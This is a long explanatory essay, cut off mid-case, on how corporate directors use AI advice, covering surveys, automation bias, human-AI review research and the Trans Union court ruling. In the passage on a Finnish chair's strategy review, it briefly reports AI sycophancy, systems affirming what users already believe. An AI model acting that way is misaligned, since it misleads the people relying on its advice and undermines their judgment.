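# Keeping meaningful human judgment when AI systems advise corporate boards

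## What a board does and how directors now use AI

A board of directors is the small group of people who govern a company on behalf of its shareholders. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, sets the company's direction, and approves decisions too large for managers to make alone, such as buying a competitor or building a factory. Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, many directors have begun consulting generative AI systems before meetings. These systems produce text in answer to a request, and can condense a long report, propose questions about it or recommend a decision. Directors remain legally answerable for what they decide. How far they can rely on such a system and still be the people deciding is an open question in company law and boardroom practice. AI researchers study a larger version of this problem when they ask how people can supervise a system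 that knows more than they do.

### What directors decide, and what they know

Most boards combine executives with non-executive directors, who work part-time, do not run the company and depend on others for information about it. Committees do much of the detailed work. An audit committee examines the accounts and often the risks, and others handle executives' pay and the search for new directors. The full board makes the biggest decisions. Pippa Begg, who runs the board-software firm Board Intelligence, told The National (2026) that these concern how to allocate resources and the plans for the year ahead. *AI in the Boardroom* (Chandler, 2026) quotes her colleague Megan Pantelides, who places policy sign-offs at one end of a spectrum of decisions and acquisitions, strategy, leadership and crises at the other. Pantelides added that boards are mostly unwilling to hand the weightier decisions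 to AI.

Non-executive directors supervise people who know far more about the company than they do. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, attributes this gap to directors serving part-time, meeting periodically and relying heavily on what management presents to them. Many also sit on several boards, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI*, which draws on conversations with more than 50 chairs, vice-chairs and committee heads in mid-2024. Chairs try to narrow the gap by organising site visits and encouraging contact with executives, but non-executives still see only some of the figures that a finance director works with all week.

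Some information that directors need is missing from board papers because nobody collected it. INSEAD Knowledge describes a board that approved a health and safety plan based on surveys that covered the firm's own employees but not its contractors. Incidents fell in-house but rose at the contractors' sites, which had not received the same attention. To find the problem, someone had to ask who was missing from the papers, since even a careful reading would not have exposed it.

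### From management's paper to the minutes

Suppose the managers of a manufacturing company want to build a factory for £200 million. Their staff write a paper that covers the cost, expected demand, alternatives and risks, and ends with a recommendation. The chief executive and the finance director revise it. The company secretary, who organises the board's business, adds it to the board pack, the papers that management sends directors before a meeting, which can easily run to 200 pages. Directors read the pack in their own time, and a committee may go over the finances first. At the meeting, managers present the proposal, the non-executive directors question them, and the chair looks for agreement or calls a vote. Afterwards the secretary writes the minutes, which are usually brief. Years later, they may be the best evidence a court has of what the directors considered.

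Management may use AI to draft the papers that directors read. *Board use of AI* (2026), a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance, a professional association, includes comments that some of the AI use around boards is by managers and governance staff preparing materials. A non-executive director who has never used a chatbot may therefore be judging a proposal that a chatbot wrote, and may not know it.

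In OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026), 54% of directors who use AI use it to summarise board papers or other documents, 53% to write or tidy minutes, 49% to draft or format agendas, and 33% to anticipate questions and prepare responses. Among directors of commercial companies, the share who summarise rises to 62%. Minutes rank high partly because the respondents include directors of small non-profits, who sometimes also do the secretary's job.

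Other uses come closer to the decision. INSEAD Knowledge describes a Swiss chair who runs board materials through ChatGPT to generate questions and options for discussion, and an Austrian chair who had a model simulate scenarios for a proposed acquisition. The scenarios helped that board conclude that the deal carried more risk than it wanted. In *Bots in the boardroom*, Birchall (2026) reports that a director at one acquisitive company has an AI system argue against every deal. A chief executive elsewhere has one play an activist investor, a shareholder who campaigns for change at a company. The head of Diligent, another seller of board software, told Birchall that this spares boards the awkwardness of a human devil's advocate. It does, but a director can close a chat window, whereas a colleague who objects can keep pressing until the chair answers, then vote no and have the minutes record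 it.

Boards also use AI to check conclusions they have already reached. A Finnish chair in the INSEAD Knowledge account asked ChatGPT to review the results of a two-day strategy retreat. Its recommendations mirrored the board's, and the board grew more confident in its direction. That agreement is weak evidence, because AI systems tend to affirm what their users already believe or want, which researchers call sycophancy. A Dutch chair got more out of a similar exercise, in which Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, confirmed three of four board conclusions and the board then debated the fourth in more depth.

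In the most far-reaching uses, the system recommends a decision or takes part in making it. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, which provides services to investment funds and handles some 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is usually the chair's job. A few boards have given a system a seat, and Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave one a vote. Begg, whose company builds AI software for boards, calls giving AI a formal vote "a dangerous leap."

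How much these uses of AI narrow the information gap depends on the material the system draws on. One chair asked the INSEAD researchers how AI could make a board more independent of management if it learns only from management's data. A summary of the factory paper will not contain a weakness that the paper leaves out. But a director who asks the same system how competitors' recent plants have fared draws on material that management did not select, and may come to the meeting with a question the finance director did not expect.

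Directors' own use of AI is separate from the company's use of it in its business. If the manufacturer has AI agents answer customers' enquiries, directors supervise that as they supervise any other operation. *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026), by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, divides that job among the full board and its committees. When directors put their own papers through a chatbot, they are relying on AI themselves. PwC surveyed about 600 directors of US public companies for its *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), and 35% named overreliance on AI that weakens human judgment as a leading concern. They were choosing up to three AI risks that worried them as overseers of a company, so the figure is a poor guide to how many worry about their own habits.

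### How many directors use AI

The most widely circulated figure on directors' use of AI comes from a survey of 104 directors of US public companies by Corporate Board Member, a publisher for directors, and the Diligent Institute. In the survey, 82% had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months, up from 66% in September 2025. *Board AI use rises* (Nolen, 2026) reported the result in June, and *Directors' Use of AI is Outpacing Governance* (2026), a note from the law firm Thompson Coburn, repeated it in August without naming the survey. Diligent has a commercial interest here because it sells the software that directors use to share documents and run meetings. The sample is also small, and the previous year Corporate Board Member (2025) described the series as a "focus-group style survey of a select group" of directors.

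Most of the uses were modest. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports that 45% used AI to prepare for discussions or compare the company with its peers, and roughly 30% to summarise board materials; 54% said their companies gave directors no guidance on AI. Some 49% had heard of board members using public, consumer-facing tools for board work, while 37% cited company-provided tools, according to the breakdown in Morrison (2026), in *AI*. Yet 96% knew of no instance of board materials being entered into a tool outside the approved environment. Both answers can be true if directors ask the public tools only general questions, but what directors have heard about one another is weak evidence either way.

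Other surveys give very different figures. OnBoard, which also sells board software, reports use by 92% of the directors among its 531 respondents. PwC's survey, which included nearly six times as many directors as Diligent's, gives 40%, up from 35% a year earlier. The wording probably explains part of the difference. A director who once asked ChatGPT to explain a cybersecurity term has used AI in connection with board work, but might hesitate to say they use it "in their oversight role", which is how PwC describes the 40%. The results probably also depend on who agrees to answer a short poll about AI.

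Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance instead surveyed mainly company secretaries, in-house lawyers and other governance staff, at 92 public and 14 private companies. Of the 73 public-company respondents who answered the question, 71% did not know whether their directors had used AI for meeting-related tasks in the previous six months, even though these are the people who assemble the board papers and write the minutes. Use is common and growing on any of these counts, but the exact share is unknown, and much of it happens where the company cannot see it.

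Another much-quoted figure comes from Board Intelligence's survey of 405 non-executive directors, chief executives and chief financial officers, at organisations with revenues above £50 million in the UK, the US, the Nordic countries and the Middle East. Birchall reports that 49% said their board was actively reviewing which decisions humans should continue to make. Chandler reports that a further 34% had discussed AI without formally proposing any change, and 15% had left the matter to management. *Board decision-making under pressure as AI forces leaders into higher-stakes choices* (Pantelides, 2026), the firm's own announcement, gives 84% for boards that had discussed the question, which is close to the sum of the 49% and the 34%. Board Intelligence also has a seller's interest in these results, and some of the respondents are executives whom boards supervise. "Reviewing" might mean a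 long project or one item on one agenda. None of these figures measures how many boards have handed a decision over to AI.

### When the judgment is still the director's

Courts look mainly at how directors reached a decision, and much less at whether it turned out well. The legal duty of care requires directors to act with reasonable care, which includes being adequately informed before deciding. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a business decision that directors made in good faith, on an informed basis and without a conflict of interest. The directors of the American company Trans Union lost that protection in 1985 because they had approved a sale on too little information. Many company statutes also contain a reliance protection, which shields directors who rely in good faith on information or advice from certain people, such as the company's officers or accountants.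 Taking advice differs from delegation because the board still makes the decision itself. When a board delegates, it hands a decision or task to someone else, for example by letting the chief executive sign contracts below a certain value.

A board that takes advice from AI can end up delegating decisions to it without anyone choosing to, even though the directors still vote and the minutes record the vote. As a working test, directors have exercised meaningful judgment if they understood the advice and its grounds, could have rejected it, and can state their own reasons for the decision. This test is not a rule of law, and a board could fail it repeatedly without ever facing a legal claim.

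A director might read only a one-page AI summary before voting on the £200 million factory. The summary gives the cost, a demand forecast under which the plant pays for itself in eight years, and management's recommendation to go ahead. A table deep in the pack shows that the forecast assumes one large customer will renew its contract, but the summary leaves this out, and the director votes yes without knowing it.

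She knew what management recommended but not what the recommendation was based on. She could have voted against it, but she had no grounds to object because she never saw the one fact that might have made her hesitate. If a shareholder later asked for her reasons, she could offer only the summary's. She had also assumed there was no problem because the summary didn't mention one. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it doesn't flag, without checking other available evidence.

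Suppose she uses the same page differently. She sees from it that the decision depends on demand, turns to the forecast, finds the contract and asks the finance director what happens if the customer leaves. He replies that the plant would run at 60% of capacity and still cover its debts. She thinks the risk is worth taking and votes yes. The summary and the vote are the same, but this time she can explain and defend the decision as her own.

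Busy directors skimmed their papers long before chatbots existed, and a director who reads only management's two-page executive summary fails the test just as badly as one who reads only an AI summary. But a director who generates a summary at home has no author to ask what was left out, whereas the author of the executive summary is usually in the room.

The harder question is how much a director must know to have "understood" the advice. No non-executive can recheck the engineering of a factory, and the law does not require them to. A reasonable standard is that the director knows what the advice is based on and what would make it wrong. Even that is a lot to ask when the same board pack holds nine other papers, which is why directors turn to the summary.

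## Experiments on people who are given a machine's advice

Most experiments on machine advice have tested students, physicians or other professionals at their own work, and few have tested executives. The experiment closest to a boardroom setting was published in Harvard Business Review in July 2025. José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders had executives forecast Nvidia's share price, then revise their forecasts after consulting either ChatGPT or their peers. The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident than those who consulted peers, and they made worse forecasts.

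The executives all forecast the same share price, which is a poor test of forecasting skill because their errors were not independent. If Nvidia's shares had jumped on news of a new product, the optimists would have looked like good forecasters, however many executives had taken part. The poor forecasts may therefore reflect Nvidia's share price in that period as much as ChatGPT's influence. The rise in confidence is better evidence of that influence, because it does not depend on what the price did next.

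Other research suggests that a language model may push forecasts upwards. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, had models forecast short-term returns from past returns and price charts. Individual shares tend to reverse their recent moves, but the models predicted that recent trends would continue and were too optimistic overall. Nvidia's shares had climbed steeply since early 2023, so a model with this bias would probably have forecast further gains.

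Executives also judge uncertainty poorly without a chatbot. An earlier version of the same work, *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024), cites surveys in which executives gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return. The actual return fell inside the range only 36% of the time. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, also gave ranges that were too narrow, but by much less. An executive who asked it for a range instead of a price might have gotten a more realistic sense of the risk.

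### What people miss and what they wrongly follow

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. The director who missed the customer contract because the AI summary left it out made an error of omission. She would make an error of commission if she followed a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence in front of her. For example, she might back a takeover on a chatbot's advice when the target's accounts in the same board pack show that it cannot repay its debts.

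*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored its systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Aviation Today (2000) reported that the 80 volunteers were students and that half of them had the aid. Such aids are designed to reduce human error, but the students who had the computer as well as their instruments made more errors than those who had only the instruments.

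*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, concluded that experts also become complacent about automated systems and that simple practice does not eliminate this. Lack of training may therefore not fully explain the results from students in a basic simulator. Complacency arose when several tasks competed for people's attention, as they do for non-executive directors when a meeting has a long agenda.

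The older research studied conventional automation, such as alarms and monitoring systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Users may overlook signs of an error or assume that the system's judgment is better than their own. For a director reading about an unfamiliar technology, that assumption will often be correct, which makes the exceptions harder to catch.

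### Ignoring good advice

People also reject machine advice that would have helped them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called this "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Seeing mistakes reduced their confidence in the algorithm more than in a person.

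Logg, Minson and Moore found in 2019 that people gave more weight to the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. The preference weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. Professionals who made forecasts regularly gave algorithms less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

The two findings are compatible, because one concerns an adviser that people have seen fail and the other mostly concerns an adviser with no visible record. A director could show both reactions in the same month. She might accept a chatbot's account of a new data-protection rule without opening the rule, then stop using the chatbot after it invents a figure about her own industry. Her knowledge of the industry protects her from the invented figure, but it may also lead her to dismiss good advice on subjects she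 knows well.

### Does better AI make people try less?

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School tested whether the quality of AI advice affects how hard people work. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick out candidates with strong mathematical ability. He could score their choices because the applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills. Some recruiters received no AI advice and some received perfect predictions, but the main comparison was between recruiters whose AI system was right about 85% of the time and those whose system was right about 75% of the time. Recruiters knew how accurate their system was. They also practised with it and learned after each practice decision whether they had been right.

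The recruiters with the weaker system made more accurate decisions than those with the better one. They spent longer on each application and were less likely to accept the recommendation automatically. The result came mainly from experienced recruiters, who improved on the weaker system's advice but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when they had the better system.

A small mathematical model in the paper explains how this can happen without anyone behaving foolishly. A candidate is either suitable or unsuitable, and the machine's signal gives the recruiter the probability of each. She can accept what the signal suggests or make the effort to find out for certain. If a correct decision is worth 1 and the effort subtracts C, checking is worthwhile only when the probability that the candidate is suitable lies between C and 1 − C.

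Suppose checking a candidate is worth the recruiter's effort only if it raises her chance of a correct decision by more than 10 percentage points. If a mediocre machine leaves her 80% sure of each candidate, she checks them all and gets every decision right. If a better machine leaves her 92% sure, she accepts its advice without checking and is wrong 8% of the time. In this model, her decisions are perfect with a useless machine, because she checks everyone, and with a perfect one, because there is nothing to correct. Accuracy falls in between, when the machine is good enough to trust but still makes mistakes.

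In the model, algorithm aversion is useful because a recruiter who underrates the machine keeps checking. This result assumes that checking always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua notes that accuracy would still dip if effort only improved the odds of being right. Directors can check whether the factory's largest customer has renewed its contract, but not whether people will want the product in eight years. An overconfident director who overrides a good forecast on that second question could make matters worse.

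Nobody has measured how often a chatbot is right about acquisitions, so directors cannot decide how much to check its advice the way these recruiters could. They are more likely to judge the system by how polished its answers are. Because polish has improved with each generation of models, directors could put in less effort even on subjects where accuracy has improved less.

### People and machines against the better of the two

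*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In most of them, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI system's input, as a board normally would.

People with AI help did considerably better than people without it, by 0.64 on Hedges' g. This scale expresses differences in standard deviations so that researchers can compare experiments that scored different things. But people and AI together did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the two was better alone. Anyone who only compares people with and without AI help can therefore miss that the AI system alone would often have done better still.

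When people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the system was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One set of experiments in the sample used the same interface and the same 73% accurate system for several tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with the system, less than the 73% they would have reached by accepting its every answer. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% of the time with the system. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject better than the machine also know better when to trust it.

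People working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone mainly in tasks where they chose from a fixed set of options. In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than either alone, though this could have been chance. A director who votes yes or no on a recommended acquisition is doing the first kind of task. A chair who has ChatGPT write questions for management is doing the second, and can discard any bad questions.

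Results vary greatly between the experiments behind this average, and the sample ends shortly after ChatGPT's release, so it contains little evidence about conversations with modern chatbots. The average is still the broadest evidence against assuming that a human check must improve a machine's decision.

Explanations did not fix the poor performance of people working with AI, and neither did telling them how confident the system was. Experiments on physicians help to show why. *AI Consilium* (2026), which proposes a benchmark for AI second opinions in medicine, reviews a trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not prevent this. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. So a director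 who reads a system's explanation may feel that she understands the advice while learning little about whether it is sound. If the advice concerns a contract, she would learn more from reading the contract than from reading the system's description of it.

### Studies with language models

Physicians have been the main professional subjects of experiments with language models. *AI Consilium* describes two randomised trials by Goh and colleagues. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 performed strongly on its own. In the other, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform the model. Everett and colleagues reported in 2026 that physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs,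 but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the system's side of the 25% line. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. Time pressure did not make them give in more often, but their errors grew larger when they did.

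The pathologists had already formed their own view and mostly kept to it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied people who could ask a chatbot before they had worked anything out. They gave 359 people seven questions of a kind that tempts people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Many people answer ten cents, but the correct answer is five. Two-thirds of the participants could consult an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer on some questions and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short justification either way.

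Participants consulted the assistant on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without an assistant answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with an assistant scored 71.0% on questions it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% on questions it was set to answer wrongly. Their average confidence was 77%, against 65% for people working alone, and it did not fall significantly when more of the assistant's answers were wrong.

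Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that a person adopts the machine's answer as her own with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, in which she gives part of the work to a tool but keeps thinking about the problem, as she would with a calculator. The director surrendered when she read only the AI summary of the factory paper, but she was offloading when she used the summary to find the weak point in the forecast.

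The 79.8% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because participants did not know that the researchers had rigged the assistant, and outside the laboratory a language model usually gets questions like these right. It was reasonable for participants who believed that to follow the assistant's advice. The researchers say that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice. But their experiment shows that participants could rarely tell the assistant's good answers from its bad ones, and that asking it made them more confident whether its answers were right or wrong.

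In one further experiment, a 30-second limit on each question lowered accuracy but left the basic pattern in place. In another, participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they had been right. They overrode, or decided against, 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, although they had money at stake and could see that the assistant made mistakes.

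### When a second look improves a decision

A reviewer who overrides a machine will sometimes correct an error and sometimes create one, so review helps only if it corrects more errors than it creates. Suppose an AI system advises on a yes-or-no choice and is right with probability p. The reviewer overrides a share c of the system's wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. Because there are only two options, each override either turns a wrong answer into the right one or a right answer into the wrong one.

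After review, the system's correct answers survive in p(1 − f) of all cases, and the reviewer rescues another (1 − p)c. Accuracy is therefore

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c.

Without review it is p. Review helps when the errors corrected outnumber the errors introduced, so (1 − p)c must be greater than pf. Rearranged, the condition is

c/f > p/(1 − p).

A system that is right 90% of the time gets 900 of 1,000 decisions right. A reviewer who catches 30% of its errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct answers fixes 30 of the 100 errors but overturns 45 of the 900 correct answers, which leaves 885 right. Accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%, even though the reviewer is six times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. To improve on the system's accuracy, the reviewer would need to be more than nine times as likely.

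| How often the AI is right | What c/f must exceed for review to help | Accuracy after review with c = 0.3 and f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 69% |
| 80% | 4 | 82% |
| 90% | 9 | 88.5% |
| 95% | 19 | 91.8% |
| 99% | 99 | 94.4% |

The same reviewer helps when the system is right less than about 86% of the time and does harm when it is right more often.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants overrode 20.2% of the wrong answers and 7.3% of the right ones, a ratio of about 2.8. People who overrode answers at those rates would improve a system only if it was right less than about 73% of the time. With payment and feedback, the ratio rose to about 5.4 and the break-even point to 84%. Both break-even points are too high, because the questions were open-ended and someone who rejected a wrong answer could still replace it with another wrong one.

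The formula counts every mistake equally, but a board would not. If an AI recommends 100 takeovers, of which 90 are good and 10 are bad, the reviewer above blocks three of the bad ones and, on average, four and a half of the good ones. If a bad takeover loses £100 million and a missed good one costs £10 million, her review saves the company £300 million and costs it £45 million. The company is £255 million better off, even though the decisions are less accurate than if it had followed every recommendation. Human review is easiest to defend for irreversible decisions that could ruin the company.

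A director can also raise c by knowing something the system does not. She may have visited the contractors' sites, or heard the finance director hesitate when asked about the customer. The formula gives no reason to ignore such information, and overrides based on it are more likely to be correct than overrides based on a general unease about machines.

Boards cannot calculate their own p, c and f, however, because they make few large decisions, the results take years to appear, and nobody learns what would have happened if the vote had gone the other way. The inequality is useful mainly as a check on the belief that human approval makes a recommendation safer. As systems improve, a reviewer must be more selective to add anything.

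### Forecasts as good as the professionals'

AI systems now forecast about as accurately as very good human forecasters on questions with a definite answer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from the forecasting platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026.

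The tie was between teams, but individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so the choice of bots mattered too. A director who consults whichever chatbot is on her phone probably won't get the accuracy of the ten best systems working together.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from a different test. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so the people and the models did not make their forecasts on the same day. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the conclusion in *Not So Fast*. It says that language models have not equalled superforecasters in its client work, though it concedes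 that the sample is small. It also argues that a system that relies on market prices will move whenever the market does, and describes a case in which superforecasters barely reacted to news that the US central bank had not confirmed, and were right. Finally, it cites the large leads that professionals held in Metaculus competitions. They did hold such leads in most earlier seasons, but the spring and summer 2026 results have made that evidence out of date.

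Superforecasters are too high a standard for most directors, few of whom are professional forecasters. The experiments suggest that when a good system is more accurate than a director, her adjustments will often make its forecasts worse. A director who wants to know whether interest rates will rise by December, or whether a regulator will approve a rival's merger this year, may do best to accept the system's forecast. She can still be exercising judgment if she understands why the system deserves trust on this kind of question, could have rejected its forecast, and can give its record as her reason.

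The decision to build the £200 million factory involves several questions of this sort, such as whether the main customer will renew its contract next year. The board must also decide things that no forecast can settle, such as how much debt the company should carry to grow and which of its other plans should wait.

### From experimental subjects to directors

Few of these studies tested directors, and few tested groups that had to reach a decision together. Nearly all used questions with a known answer, because researchers can score only those. Solving seven puzzles with one correct number each is very different from discussing whether to enter the Indian market. The way attention declines probably carries over to boards, because it depends more on workload and trust than on the subject. The percentages do not carry over, so the 79.8% is not an estimate of the share of bad AI advice that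 a board would accept.

Groups could make better decisions than individuals. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined several people and several AI systems were the most accurate, because people and machines made different errors that cancelled each other out. A board already has several people, but their errors cancel out only if they form their views separately. Ten directors who have all read the same AI summary before the meeting may all miss what it left out, and their agreement is then little better evidence than one director's opinion.

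Directors can also postpone a decision and ask for better information, an option that most of these experiments did not offer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice made people less willing to admit that they did not know, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, so the effect of mostly correct advice is unknown. If the effect holds in boardrooms, the harm would be hard to see. A director who would have asked management for a proper demand forecast might instead take one from a chatbot and vote.

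Legal responsibility might keep directors more alert than experimental subjects, but the evidence from aviation is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly simulated routes in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots more accountable for their performance did not significantly change how well they did. Pilots who said they felt personally accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. When describing how they had reached a decision, pilots also tended to remember seeing the cues they expected, even if those cues had never appeared. A director asked two years later why she voted for a factory might likewise sincerely say that she had checked a contract she never opened.

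## Trans Union and Rural/Metro: two boards that relied on their advisers

When shareholders sue over a decision, a judge can compare what the directors remember considering with the papers, emails and minutes from the time. In January 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court did this in a case about Trans Union, whose directors had agreed to sell the company after a two-hour meeting. Delaware Litigation's *Smith v. Van Gorkom Revisited* (2008) quotes the law professor Stephen Bainbridge as calling the ruling arguably the most important corporate law decision of the 20th century. Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts set the rules for boards across the country.

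### The Saturday meeting

Trans Union leased railway cars. It had plenty of cash but too little taxable income to use its accumulated tax credits. Jerome Van Gorkom, its chairman and chief executive, had lobbied Congress for a solution, and by August 1980 he was convinced that none was coming. Selling Trans Union to a company with enough taxable profit to use the credits was a possible solution, but not an urgent one. According to the majority opinion in the Delaware Supreme Court's *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, the forecast the board saw in July projected income growth of about 20% a year and did not list a sale among the company's options.

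Donald Romans, the finance director, had made rough calculations for a leveraged buyout, in which the buyer borrows most of the price and the company's own cash later repays the loans. He found that $50 a share would be very easy to finance and $60 very difficult. Van Gorkom ruled out a buyout by Trans Union's managers because of the conflict of interest, but said he would take $55 for his own 75,000 shares. He then had the company's controller test that price. At $55 a share, the company would cost $690 million. If a buyer put in $200 million and borrowed the rest, Trans Union's cash flow and the sale of some weaker divisions would repay all but $50–80 million of the debt within five years.

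This calculation shows what a buyer could afford, not what the company was worth. If Van Gorkom had allowed eight years for repayment, the same method would have produced a higher price with no change in Trans Union's business.

On 13 September, Van Gorkom suggested $55 to Jay Pritzker, a takeover investor he knew socially. Pritzker was interested within days and demanded a decision by the evening of Sunday 21 September. Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon on the Saturday without telling most directors its purpose or inviting Salomon Brothers, the company's investment bank. An hour before the meeting he told his senior managers about the deal, and nearly all opposed it. Romans thought the price was too low.

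At the board meeting Van Gorkom spoke for twenty minutes. He did not explain how he had arrived at $55 or disclose that he had proposed the figure himself. Copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study them. Romans said his calculations were not a valuation, but that $55 was at the beginning of a fair range. Some directors later testified that a lawyer had warned them of lawsuits if they refused the offer. After about two hours, the board approved the sale. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party he was hosting for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera, though neither he nor any other director had read it.

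### Why the directors lost their protection

Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company's interests. Whoever challenges the decision must prove otherwise. Nobody accused Trans Union's directors of fraud or self-dealing, so the deciding question was whether they had informed themselves of all the material information reasonably available to them.

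Directors can be somewhat careless without losing the presumption. The court set the threshold at gross negligence, which Delaware judges have elsewhere described as reckless indifference or conduct beyond the bounds of reason. The majority held that Trans Union's directors were grossly negligent because they did not know about Van Gorkom's part in setting the price or what the company was worth, and because they approved its sale in two hours, without notice, when there was no emergency.

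The directors could have learned much of what they needed to know by asking questions at the meeting. No director asked Romans why he put $55 at the bottom of his range, asked to see his study, or asked whether his staff could value the company before Pritzker's deadline, which was still 36 hours away. The court presumed that Romans, if asked, would have said that his figures were preliminary and that senior managers thought the offer inadequate.

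The directors had serious arguments. The offer of $55 a share was about 45% above the market price of $38. But the directors themselves believed that the market undervalued Trans Union, so the court held that the premium could not show whether $55 was enough. The directors also argued that a better bidder could have come forward over the following months, but the original agreement barred Trans Union from seeking one. On 8 October the board approved amendments meant to lift that ban, again without seeing the text, and the amendments made a better offer harder to accept. In December the investment firm KKR offered $60 a share and withdrew within hours. Van Gorkom did not mention the offer at that afternoon's board meeting because he considered it no longer open.

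Finally, the directors pointed to their experience. Four of the five outside directors were chief executives, and all the directors knew the company well. This persuaded two of the five justices, and they dissented. One of them, John McNeilly, argued that people with so much experience of Trans Union could judge an offer for it quickly. The majority replied that experience was no substitute for information about the company's value.

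Under the working test of meaningful human judgment, Trans Union's directors could have rejected the offer and could give a reason for accepting it, the premium, but they did not understand the grounds of the advice. Van Gorkom's figure came from a calculation about repaying loans, and the directors treated it as an estimate of the company's value. A director who receives a price from an AI system can make the same mistake if she does not know what the system was asked to calculate.

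### What careless directors risk today

The court sent the case back to the trial judge to determine how much more than $55 the shares had been worth. The parties instead settled for about $23.5 million. Insurers paid $10 million, and the Pritzker side paid most of the rest. Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a note for law students, calls it the only case in which Delaware courts imposed damages on disinterested directors for breaching their duty of care. The price of directors' liability insurance rose sharply.

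In 1986 Delaware's legislature responded with section 102(b)(7) of the state's corporation law. It lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, but not for disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of the law or improper personal benefits. Such clauses are now standard, so directors who are careless but honest mainly risk embarrassment or an order blocking the deal. According to the casebook, a Delaware court would be unlikely to impose liability on the Trans Union facts today even without one.

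The Delaware Court of Chancery's April 2026 ruling in *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas* illustrates how much freedom the business judgment rule gives directors. The case concerned Market Basket, a New England grocery chain with ninety stores and annual revenue of almost $8 billion. Three outside directors had suspended and then dismissed its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, who had run the business profitably for nearly two decades. He had resisted board oversight, and the directors had heard rumours that his lieutenants were preparing a staff walkout and a customer boycott. Similar protests after an earlier board dismissed him in 2014 had cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

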